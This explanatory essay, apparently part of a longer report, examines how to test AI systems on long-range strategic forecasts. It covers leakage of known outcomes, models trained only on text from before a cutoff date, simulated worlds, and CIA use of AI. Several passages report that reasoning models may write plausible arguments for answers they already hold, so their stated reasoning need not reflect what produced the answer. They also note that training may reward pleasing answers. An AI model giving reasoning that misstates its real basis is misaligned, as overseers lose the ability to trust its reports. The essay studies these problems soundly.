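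They did much better on the older set. With real ignorance their average Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time. On the older questions, with no instruction to forget, it was 0.11. The instruction closed just under half of that gap, which implies a score of about 0.17. (The paper prints 0.11 in one place and 0.13 in another for the instructed models, but neither fits its own figure for the gap.)

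Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on both sets, 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the older questions were not much easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after the cutoff of GPT-5.1 but mostly before that of DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, but GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

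The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, it would be difficult to test a model on the Cold War, since few events have had more coverage than the Soviet collapse.

Three of the nine models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They appeared to follow the instruction more carefully than the others, and 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. But their advantage on the older questions was larger than that of the other models (0.086 against 0.064 when answering directly, and 0.097 against 0.067 when told to reason step by step). Li and colleagues think that training rewards these models both for following instructions and for being right, so they learn to write an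 acceptable argument for an answer they already have. The study did not test this explanation. The three were also among the most capable models tested, so they may simply have memorized more.

A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether its forecast drew on information about the outcome. In one example, a Gemini model was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Its reasoning cited the rarity of such ceasefires and a starting figure of 10 to 20%, and its answer was 4%. The same text could have come from a cautious forecaster or from a model whose training data showed that the war had continued.

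Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff date they had been given, then recall relevant facts with their dates. On questions where a later event affected the answer only indirectly, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the extra thinking brought up more of what it was supposed to ignore. Even the best method failed on about a third of these questions, and a long-range forecast depends on many indirect effects.

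### Questions chosen with the outcome in mind

A model that doesn't remember an outcome can still infer it from the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if a tester in 2025 already has the answer, it must be no. A model can work this out without knowing anything about her health. An early event had settled at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test in this way, and at least 10% of the questions in another were trivial for similar reasons.

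Writing new questions from old news is worse, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what did not, and a question based on a report tends to contain details nobody would have asked about beforehand. One data set included a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of that data set's yes-or-no questions correctly by using patterns in how its creators had written them.

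Testing a model only on the agencies' famous failures would be a similar mistake, because a model that always contradicts the official view would appear highly accurate.

Search tools also leak later information to the models being tested. Forecasting systems often search the web, and testers try to restrict them to pages from before the test date. But websites change their pages without changing the date, and a modern search engine ranks old pages by what later turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with Covid-19. Similarly, a search for Soviet weapons among documents from 1975 could favor the documents that later proved important.

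The stated training cutoffs are not fully reliable either. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when testers told it the cutoff was November, it described a meeting between President Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. Its answer may have been a guess based on earlier reports of the plan. An error of a few weeks would invalidate a test on the next month's news but matters little for a ten-year forecast.

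### Models with no later text

The more thorough solution is to train a model from scratch only on text written before a chosen date. Such a period-bounded model has no knowledge of later events to suppress, provided that its developers have dated the text correctly. The table lists the main period-bounded models. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

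| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | End of 1930 |
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 70 billion | Each year from 1999 to 2024 |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 1 trillion | Each year from 2013 to 2024 |

The later series came from finance. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built ChronoGPT and a sister series so that economists could test trading strategies on old news without leakage of later information. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained the larger PIT-4B. It averaged 58% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, compared with 49% for ChronoGPT and 69% for an ordinary model of the same size. Historians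 and computer scientists built most of the models with earlier cutoffs. According to daily.dev, a site for programmers, the University of Zurich team behind Ranke-4B intended it for exploring past worldviews without hindsight.

Dating the text is the hardest part. In an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025) about whether modern text had slipped into Ranke-4B's training data, DGoettlich, one of the model's developers, said that the team dropped documents whose dates it doubted and used the latest date where several were possible. Even text of the right age can contain newer material, such as a library stamp, a catalog number or a modern editor's introduction. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe removing as much of this material as they could from the books and records used to train TypewriterLM.

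They still found leaks. TypewriterLM could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to library records, which may date every volume of a journal by the year of its first issue. A journal founded in 1890 could therefore bring in articles from the 1960s.

Luo and colleagues tested whether models knew about events after their cutoffs by asking each model about 1,744 historical events. By the strictest standard, which required the right year and some real information, one version of TypewriterLM could describe 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, but only 6.2% of the events before it. A model that can describe so few of the events it was trained to know about will also fail to describe most later events that leaked into its training data.

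Talkie retains more information, including more from after its 1930 cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that the developers filtered the training text with software that looks for phrases from the wrong period. An early version could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany afterwards. But *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, in The Decoder, reports that the same model's output expressed doubt that a second world war would happen. A tester therefore can't assume that a model lacks information about an event just because its answers suggest so.

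Scanning software also introduces errors into old text by misreading worn type. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

A model trained only on old books can't hold a conversation without further training, which usually relies on modern examples. Luo and colleagues avoided these by drawing TypewriterLM's example answers from the wording of pre-1913 documents. Talkie's developers started with etiquette manuals and encyclopedias but then used Claude, a modern model, to grade its answers. After this training, the smaller version of Talkie answered in bulleted lists.

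### No ten-year scores yet

No published test appears to have scored a period-bounded model on forecasts ten or more years ahead. The closest is a check for leaks of later data into training, in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave chat versions of ChronoGPT a list of three consecutive American presidents and asked for the next name. The version with a 1999 cutoff was wrong about all five later elections in the test, from 2000 to 2024. The researchers welcomed these errors, because a correct answer might have meant a leak. The check is nearly worthless as a forecasting test, because no sensible person in 1999 would have named Barack Obama, and for the 2000 election the model answered Bill Clinton, who could not run again.

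Levine and colleagues came closer to measuring foresight by calculating the probability Talkie assigned to the wording of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probabilities fell for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This is suggestive, but a sentence about a television broadcast would get a low probability partly because the words are new to the model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish, cites research showing that language models get worse on text from after their training period and that increasing their size alone does not fix this.

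A period-bounded model should at least represent its own period well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. It first measured how much probability each model gave to the authentic answer compared with wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie had the best Brier score, 0.157, but its "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on web text, did only slightly worse at 0.163.

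When the models had to write their own answers, Talkie did far worse than the commercial ones.

| Type of question | Talkie, chat version | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 6.3 | 93.0 |
| Writing a passage that fits the period | 32.9 | 71.4 |
| Knowledge and inference | 22.6 | 96.1 |

Underwood and colleagues scaled the writing questions so that genuine passages would average about 90, and even GPT-6 Astra fell some way short. They describe how modern models overdo the period style, for example by making women in novels exaggeratedly pious. They suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that know a great deal and reflect on it, rather than from models kept ignorant. That approach may suit a conversation with a Victorian, but not a forecasting test, which needs a model that doesn't know what happened. Talkie's low score on knowledge and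 inference is more worrying for forecasting, because a model that struggles with questions from period textbooks and reference books will not produce a good strategic forecast.

### Forecasting a world that can run again

Another way to avoid the wait is to simulate a world whose future no model can have read about. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used three simulations. Micropolis is an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, FreeCiv is a strategy game in which five civilizations compete, and Starsim models the spread of a disease. The researchers ran each simulation to a certain point, wrote a report on the world's condition and history, and asked 24 models what would happen next.

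They then ran the same world forward 1,000 times with different random events. If a city has a major fire in 300 of the runs, the true probability was 30%, and a model's forecast of 50% was wrong by 20 percentage points, whether or not any particular run had a fire. Real history provides only one outcome, and luck makes it hard to judge a forecast from that alone. The researchers can also score forecasts about policies that a government might never carry out, such as a vaccination campaign, by adding the policy to one set of runs and leaving it out of another.

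The models forecast 3 to 10 game years ahead in Micropolis, 30 to 150 turns ahead in FreeCiv, and 20 or 40 days ahead in Starsim. More capable models generally did better. But in Micropolis every model overestimated the risk of rare events, giving them average probabilities of 5 to 30% when the true average was 1.5%. Errors in forecasting the city's statistics nearly doubled as the horizon grew from 3 to 10 game years.

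FreeCiv was harder to forecast. For events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, no model did as well as a simple rule that used the average result from other games. The rule had an unfair advantage, since analysts forecasting the Soviet Union had no comparable set of outcomes to average. The models also underestimated growth. At the longest horizon, figures that they gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded were exceeded 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of real American measles data from 1928 to 1962, where outcomes exceeded the equivalent figures 82% of the time after 20 weeks.

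The American estimates of Soviet ICBMs in the mid-1960s were also too low, but those of the 1970s and 1980s were too high. A model that learned from FreeCiv to raise its high figures would have done better on the 1960s buildup and worse on the later modernization. Lee and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether skill gained in simulations carries over to real forecasting.

The simulations leave out much of what makes intelligence work difficult. Their rules never change, whereas the rules of Soviet politics changed under Gorbachev. Nobody in the city hides a weapons program, boasts about one that does not exist, or acts on the forecast. Lee and colleagues add that the models' training text probably covered the games. They also note that the models were given only a written report, while the true probabilities came from the complete state of the simulation, so no forecaster could have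 scored perfectly. The researchers used the lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the results may understate the models' abilities.

### A model from 1975

None of the models in the table is suitable for the test described at the start of this section. The closest earlier models are the StoriesLM family, which Luo and colleagues mention. They are very small and have cutoffs from 1900 to 1963. ChronoGPT's cutoffs begin in 1999. Copyright is probably one reason for the gap. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because American works up to then are in the public domain. A researcher who needed a 1975 model would have to build it and get permission to use a great deal of text.

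The researcher would first decide what counts as available in 1975. Newspapers have exact dates, so the researcher could include them up to the day before the agencies issued the estimate. Most books give only a year, so it is safer to leave out any published in 1975. Earlier NIEs are harder to decide on because the agencies wrote them before 1975 but released them decades later. Including them would give the model some of the secret information that analysts had, but officials chose which ones to release after they knew how events had turned out, and the published collections contain modern introductions.

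After training the model and teaching it to answer questions from period documents, the researcher would check for leaks of later information by asking about events from 1966 to 1975 and from 1976 to 1985. If the model can describe 30% of the earlier events and none of the later ones, the 1975 cutoff is probably sound. If it can describe only 3% of the earlier events, its failure to describe the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan is little evidence that the cutoff held. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, stress that the cutoff has to hold in the finished system as well as in the model before conversational training.

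The researcher then asks the model what share of the missiles and bombers in their 1975 force the Soviets will have replaced by 1985. The researcher must decide beforehand whether a newer version of an old bomber counts as a replacement, and should ask for a range with probabilities as well as a single figure. The model should also answer every other question for which the estimate gave a projection, including the number of warheads.

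If the model answers 60%, it beats the agencies by about 30 points. But someone who knew nothing about the Soviet Union and answered 50% would have missed by less than ten points, so a weak model that hedges toward the middle would also appear more accurate than the agencies. The score begins to show forecasting skill only if the model also beats simple rules, such as always answering 50%, on many questions.

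Most of the questions in one estimate depend on how quickly the Soviets were building. Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecaster can get the top score on a test by basing every answer on one such assumption. A model that assumed the Soviets would be slow would do very well forecasting from 1975 and very badly forecasting from 1965, when the agencies' forecasts were far too low. The researcher would need models with several cutoffs, perhaps 1960, 1965, 1970 and 1975, and would give credit only for beating the simple rules at most of those cutoffs.

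The model would lack several things that the analysts had:

- **Secret evidence.** The analysts had satellite photographs and data from Soviet missile tests. The researcher could give the model a briefing taken from the declassified estimate, with the projections removed, and compare its answers with and without it. The briefing would still reflect the analysts' view of which weapons were nearly ready, which was part of what they got wrong.
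- **Size.** The largest model in the table has 13 billion parameters and does badly on period textbook questions. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would be a big improvement but still far behind current systems.
- **Enough of the right text.** TypewriterLM's text is almost entirely books from Harvard's library, and Talkie's is mainly in English. A 1975 model built in the same way would know Soviet military writing mostly through translations, and would know little about how Soviet factories actually worked, because few people outside them did.

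A good score across several cutoffs would show that public text of the time contained enough information to improve on the official forecasts. This would matter to historians because it would weaken the defense that nobody could reasonably have known better. It would not show that any actual analyst would have reached the same answer. Yakura and colleagues caution that a period-bounded model doesn't establish what people of its time believed. A good score would also reveal little about the far larger models people use today, which have little in common with this one except the basic training method. A bad score would be even less informative, because a small model can fail on a question that a good analyst could have answered.

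A cheaper trial is already possible with the 1999 version of ChronoGPT, which is free to download. Researchers could ask it the questions behind *Global Trends 2015*, which appeared in 2000, such as whether North Korea would be able to hit the United States with a missile by 2015, and check its answers against the known outcomes. The model would probably do badly, since the chat version won only 13% of its comparisons with another small model in a test of following instructions. But the trial would provide a first ten-year score, and testing the later yearly versions could show whether the scores improve.

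## What a long-range record can show about AI strategic assessments

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), he also expects AI "co-workers" on all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They will draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes Ellis as saying they "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He expects CIA officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

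No agency appears to have published an AI-written long-range estimate. But anyone can already ask a model for a judgment about 2041, and analysts who use software to draft key judgments will probably use it for long-range ones too. Someone who reads such a judgment in 2026 can't check how the system's earlier 15-year judgments turned out, because none has reached its target date.

### How the agencies say they check AI

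ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive signed in January and later amended, sets the agencies' main rules on AI. Staff remain accountable for any analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge or reject the AI's findings. Agencies must label data that AI produced or substantially influenced, unless secrecy prevents it. They must list their models in a central registry, audit them periodically and test them for unexpected changes in performance. Most of these rules do not apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified. According to Federal News Network, a separate ODNI standard from December 2024 covers how analysts cite commercial information, including services that run on AI.

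These are sensible rules for a tool in daily use, but none of them requires anyone to check an AI-assisted forecast once its target date arrives. An audit in 2027 can show whether a model works as well as it did in 2026, but not whether its forecasts for 2041 are accurate.

The directive also requires the agencies to base their risk management on a Biden-era memorandum, which President Trump replaced on June 5, 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

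*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) reports that a military planning model answered 73% of yes-or-no geopolitical questions correctly at 12 months and 59% at 60 months. But the model's training material ran to 2026. Any real five-year forecast that had come due by then started in 2021 or earlier, so the training text may well have contained the answer. The paper also treats a Brier score below 0.25 as a sign of good calibration, though anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time. These figures are therefore almost no guide to how the model would do over the next five years.

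### A verdict on a retired model

Suppose an analyst asks a model in December 2026 whether China will have more than 2,000 nuclear warheads in 2041. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after releasing it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for programmers in July 2025, less than five months after launching it. Even if the analyst's agency keeps each model for two years, it will be using the seventh successor by the time anyone can check the answer.

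An agency may also have to drop a model for reasons unrelated to progress. In early 2026 the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools after the company refused to ease its limits on using them for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ellis said, without naming Anthropic, that the CIA wanted several vendors so that no single company could constrain it.

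Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve its released models for as long as the company exists, so a reviewer in 2041 may be able to query the 2026 model again. This helps only a little, because the reviewer would be grading a model that almost nobody still uses.

The verdict could still be informative about things that outlast the model, such as the procedure for using it, the type of question, or a bias that successive models share. The agencies' history partly supports the point about procedure. They projected Soviet forces in much the same way from 1974 to 1986 and kept making the same error, so the failure of the 1974 forecast was a good reason to doubt the 1986 one. But an AI procedure, which includes things such as the instructions, the documents supplied and the human review, would have to last until 2041 in recognizable form. That is unlikely if the CIA moves from drafting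 assistants to teams of agents within ten years.

Findings about which types of question are hard should last longer, because they partly reflect how predictable the world is. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked models about a Middle East war that began in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. At each of 11 dated points, the models received only the news available at the time. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many actors. If people also find that type of question hard, later models probably will too.

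There is also some evidence that models share biases. In the war study, the models generally expected rapid containment at first and later shifted toward describing a longer regional conflict. In Lee and colleagues' simulated city, all 24 models overestimated the risk of rare events.

An old model's errors are a fair guide to a new model's errors if the two give similar answers to the same questions. Suppose a 2026 model and its 2028 replacement forecast similar dates for 20 weapons programs, and most of the programs due by 2031 are late. The agency should then also distrust the replacement's dates for the programs due after 2031. But someone has to compare the models when one replaces the other, before the outcomes could appear in either model's training text. If a reviewer waits until 2041, the model then in use will have been trained on text that contains the outcomes.

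### Forty judgments that amount to three tests

An AI system asked about East Asia in 2041 might make 40 judgments about trade, alliances, defense budgets and borders. A war between China and the United States over Taiwan could make most of those judgments wrong. Forty forecasts made in 1985 about Eastern Europe in 1995 would have had the same problem, because nearly all would have assumed that the Soviet Union still existed.

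A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n judgments have an average correlation of r between their outcomes, they are worth about as much as this number of independent judgments:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r is 0, the outcome of one judgment doesn't help predict the others, and if r is 1, they all come true or all fail. With 40 judgments and an r of 0.3, the formula gives 40 / 12.7, or about 3.

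The formula comes from how much luck can move the overall score. If the n judgments are independent, the share that come true has variance v/n, where v is the variance of a single judgment. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each judgment tends to move with the other n − 1. The formula gives the number of independent judgments for which luck would move the score by the same amount.

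Suppose each judgment has a 75% chance of coming true. With 40 independent judgments, the standard deviation of the success rate is about 7 percentage points, so a success rate of 50% would be strong evidence that something was wrong. If each pair of judgments has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation rises to about 24 points, and a success rate of 50% could easily be bad luck.

| Average correlation | 40 judgments | 400 judgments | 4,000 judgments | Upper limit |
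|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 400 | 4,000 | None |
| 0.05 | 14 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the actual value for strategic judgments. But even at a correlation of 0.05, 4,000 judgments provide only as much information as about 20 independent ones.

The thousands of questions an AI system can answer in an afternoon add little evidence about its accuracy, because they cover the same 15 years of history and the number of independent tests can never exceed 1/r. Asking the same question a thousand times averages out random variation in the model's answers, but there is still only one outcome to compare the average with.

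Adding unrelated subjects provides more evidence than adding questions on the same subjects. If 40 judgments fall into four unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, they provide about as much evidence as 4.4 independent tests, or roughly one per group. Forty judgments on 40 unrelated subjects would provide 40 independent tests, but that many unrelated strategic subjects are hard to find because a major war or depression would affect many of them at once.

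Correlation also makes it risky to pick the best of many models. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test on American politics in 2025, with forecasts made before the 2024 election. A model that treats one election result as certain has about a 50% chance of an excellent score, so it is much more likely to come first than a model that gives probabilities that reflect the uncertainty. If an agency tests 20 models, the winner may have just guessed the main event correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a new forecast date. For 15-year forecasts, four consecutive periods would take 60 years.

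### Whether the human record carries over to AI

The best reason to apply the human record to AI is that many past errors came from the task itself. If a government has not decided how many missiles to build, neither a person nor a model can discover the number. Either can also fail to account for weapons programs running late, and a statement that something "could" happen is just as hard to score when a model writes it.

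Models may also inherit human conclusions from the expert writing they are trained on. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can copy human forecasts that appear in its training text or search results. A model trained on the writing of 1958 would probably have repeated the assumption, shared by nearly everyone then, that relations between Moscow and Beijing would stay as they were.

There are also good reasons to doubt that results from human analysts apply to AI systems. Open Philanthropy was cautious about applying results even from one group of people to another. Many of its own staff had spent hours on calibration training and knew to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), while probably few if any of the experts in Tetlock's early studies had such training. An AI system differs from a Cold War analyst far more than those two groups differ from each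 other. Unlike MacEachin, a model has no career to lose by writing something radical, though its training may reward answers that people like.

The models' errors may also differ in direction from those in the old estimates. Smith found resistance to change in the old estimates, while Lee and colleagues' models gave unlikely events too much weight in the simulated city. Giving such events more weight, the obvious remedy for resistance to change, would have made the models' forecasts worse.

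By the same formula, ten analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent analysts, while ten copies of one model, with a correlation of 0.9, are worth about 1.1. Some of the most accurate judgments in the old record were dissents, such as the Army's and Navy's lower missile forecasts in the late 1950s and the CIA's doubts about Gorbachev in 1989. Such dissents may become rarer if every agency drafts with the same model. Using several vendors could help, though they train their models on much of the same text.

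AI may also change the world it is forecasting. Most of the evidence on how often weapons programs run late comes from decades when AI played little part in designing weapons. If AI greatly speeds up that work, an analyst who adds the usual allowance for delay will predict dates for new weapons that are too late.

The old record is therefore more useful for deciding how to write and score an AI's judgments than for correcting them. A reader in 2026 has good reason to ask the system for dates, definitions and probabilities, but little basis for adjusting its answer by any particular amount. Nobody has tested whether a model's 15-year forecasts of 70% come true 70% of the time, so a reader given a 70% chance of an event in 2041 should at least compare that figure with a base rate before relying on it.

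### What a reviewer can check early

A reviewer can find some faults before 2041. The table rates four early checks by how well they would have worked on the old estimates.

| Check | What it would have caught | What it would have missed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Opposing judgments on Algeria in 1956, and Soviet force projections that implied an unlikely rise in spending | The missile gap, since a consistent forecast can be wrong | High, with no wait |
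| A stored yearly scorecard | ICBM forecasts that kept rising from 1965 to 1967, and a bomber that was always years away | Events nobody had listed, such as the Asian financial crisis | High after several years |
| Dated intermediate claims | The North Korean missiles expected by 2005 | The failure of the 1977 oil forecast, which still looked nearly right in 1985 | Moderate |
| Whether the main forces were named | Early explanations of the Soviet slowdown that left out productivity | The speed of African independence | Low |

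Consistency is especially easy to check with AI, because a reviewer can ask a model the same question in dozens of forms. Suppose a model gives a war a 10% chance within five years and 12% within 15. If the risk stayed constant, the 15-year figure would be 27%, so the two forecasts fit together only if there is reason to expect the danger to fall sharply after the first five years. In 2025 Paleka and colleagues described language models' forecasts as not very consistent, so a reviewer would probably find many such faults on the first day.

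To keep a yearly scorecard, reviewers ask the same questions every year and compare the answers with those of the past decade, much as the CIA's 1989 evaluation recommended. AI complicates this comparison because an answer can change when either the evidence or the model changes. Suppose that in 2027 a model puts the chance of an event at 40%. A year later, the same model gives 45% based on new evidence, and its replacement gives 60% based on that same evidence. The new evidence accounts for 5 points of the increase and the new model for 15. A reviewer who saw only the 40% and 60% would think the evidence had changed much more than it had.

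To separate the two effects, an agency has to run both models side by side before it retires the old one. ODNI's directive already requires at least 30 days' notice of expected AI changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, which is plenty of time to put a few hundred questions to both models.

Besides the model's name, the agency also has to record the exact version, its standing instructions, the documents it was given and the date. Developers can change the standing instructions after release. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported set of instructions for Claude that mentioned President Trump's January 2025 inauguration, which took place after the model's training cutoff. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI tools make it practical to log the alternative hypotheses and doubts about sources usually left out of a finished paper. Such a log would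 help reviewers greatly, although a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer.

*Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adapt continuously. Reviewers of such a system will have no fixed forecast to score unless someone saves dated versions of its assessments.

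A question about 2041 can include figures for 2029, 2031 and 2036, and these are more useful if the reviewer decides beforehand how to treat delays. Li, Li and Zhou saved the models' answers to 42 questions about the war so that later researchers could check them without hindsight. They caution that the right answer to some may be "not yet" instead of "no". Without a rule set in advance, a reviewer of the CIA's oil forecast could have gone on saying "not yet" for most of a decade. Because all 42 questions concern one war, they provide far fewer than 42 independent tests.

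The weakest of these tests is whether an assessment named the main forces. Smith thought a good paper should describe the forces at work, identify what might change them, and judge the relative likelihood of a few alternative futures. That was a reasonable standard for analysts with limited space. An AI system can list 50 forces in a few seconds, and some are bound to matter. A reviewer could make the test harder by asking the system to choose three and state what evidence would show that each was weakening.

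### Using AI to score the old estimates

AI could also help by scoring the human record. Smith argued against scoring partly because he thought a complete audit would require checking at least 25,000 judgments. AI largely removes that objection. At one minute per judgment, a single AI system would need about 17 days, and several copies could finish in a few days.

An AI scorer could also apply a fixed rule more consistently than a team of people. Smith asked how far the true number would have to exceed a forecast of 500 missiles before the forecast counted as wrong. A reviewer can set the limit at, say, 10% and have the system apply it to every projection.

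Even a small error rate matters when most judgments are right. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for an AI system that used web searches to decide how forecasting questions had turned out. If 95% of the 25,000 old judgments were right, as Smith guessed, a scorer with a 5% error rate would correctly identify about 1,190 of the 1,250 false ones but also mark about 1,190 true ones as false. Half of the judgments it marked false would therefore be true. People would have to check all of the roughly 2,400 marked judgments, but that is much easier than checking 25,000. The scorer's error rate would probably be higher for obscure events of the 1950s than for recent news.

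Using AI only partly resolves Smith's objection that a paper's tone can matter more than its sentences. A model can process a whole estimate and describe the impression it leaves, but its training data will usually include accounts of the outcome. It might rate the September 1962 estimate on Cuba as confident in tone because so many historians have complained that it was. Hindsight would also affect its ratings of which judgments were easy. A model trained only on text from before the outcome would avoid this problem, if someone built one that could interpret estimates well enough.

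Other objections remain as strong as before, because AI can't recover a fact that nobody recorded or test a conditional judgment whose condition was never met. But it can search newly opened archives faster than people, which will settle some old questions.

An agency should also avoid using a model to grade estimates written by that model or a closely related one. Doing so would repeat a weakness of the 1950s validity studies. A grader that shares the writer's assumptions may not notice when one of them is false. People and a model from another developer could grade a random sample of the same judgments to show how often the verdicts differ.
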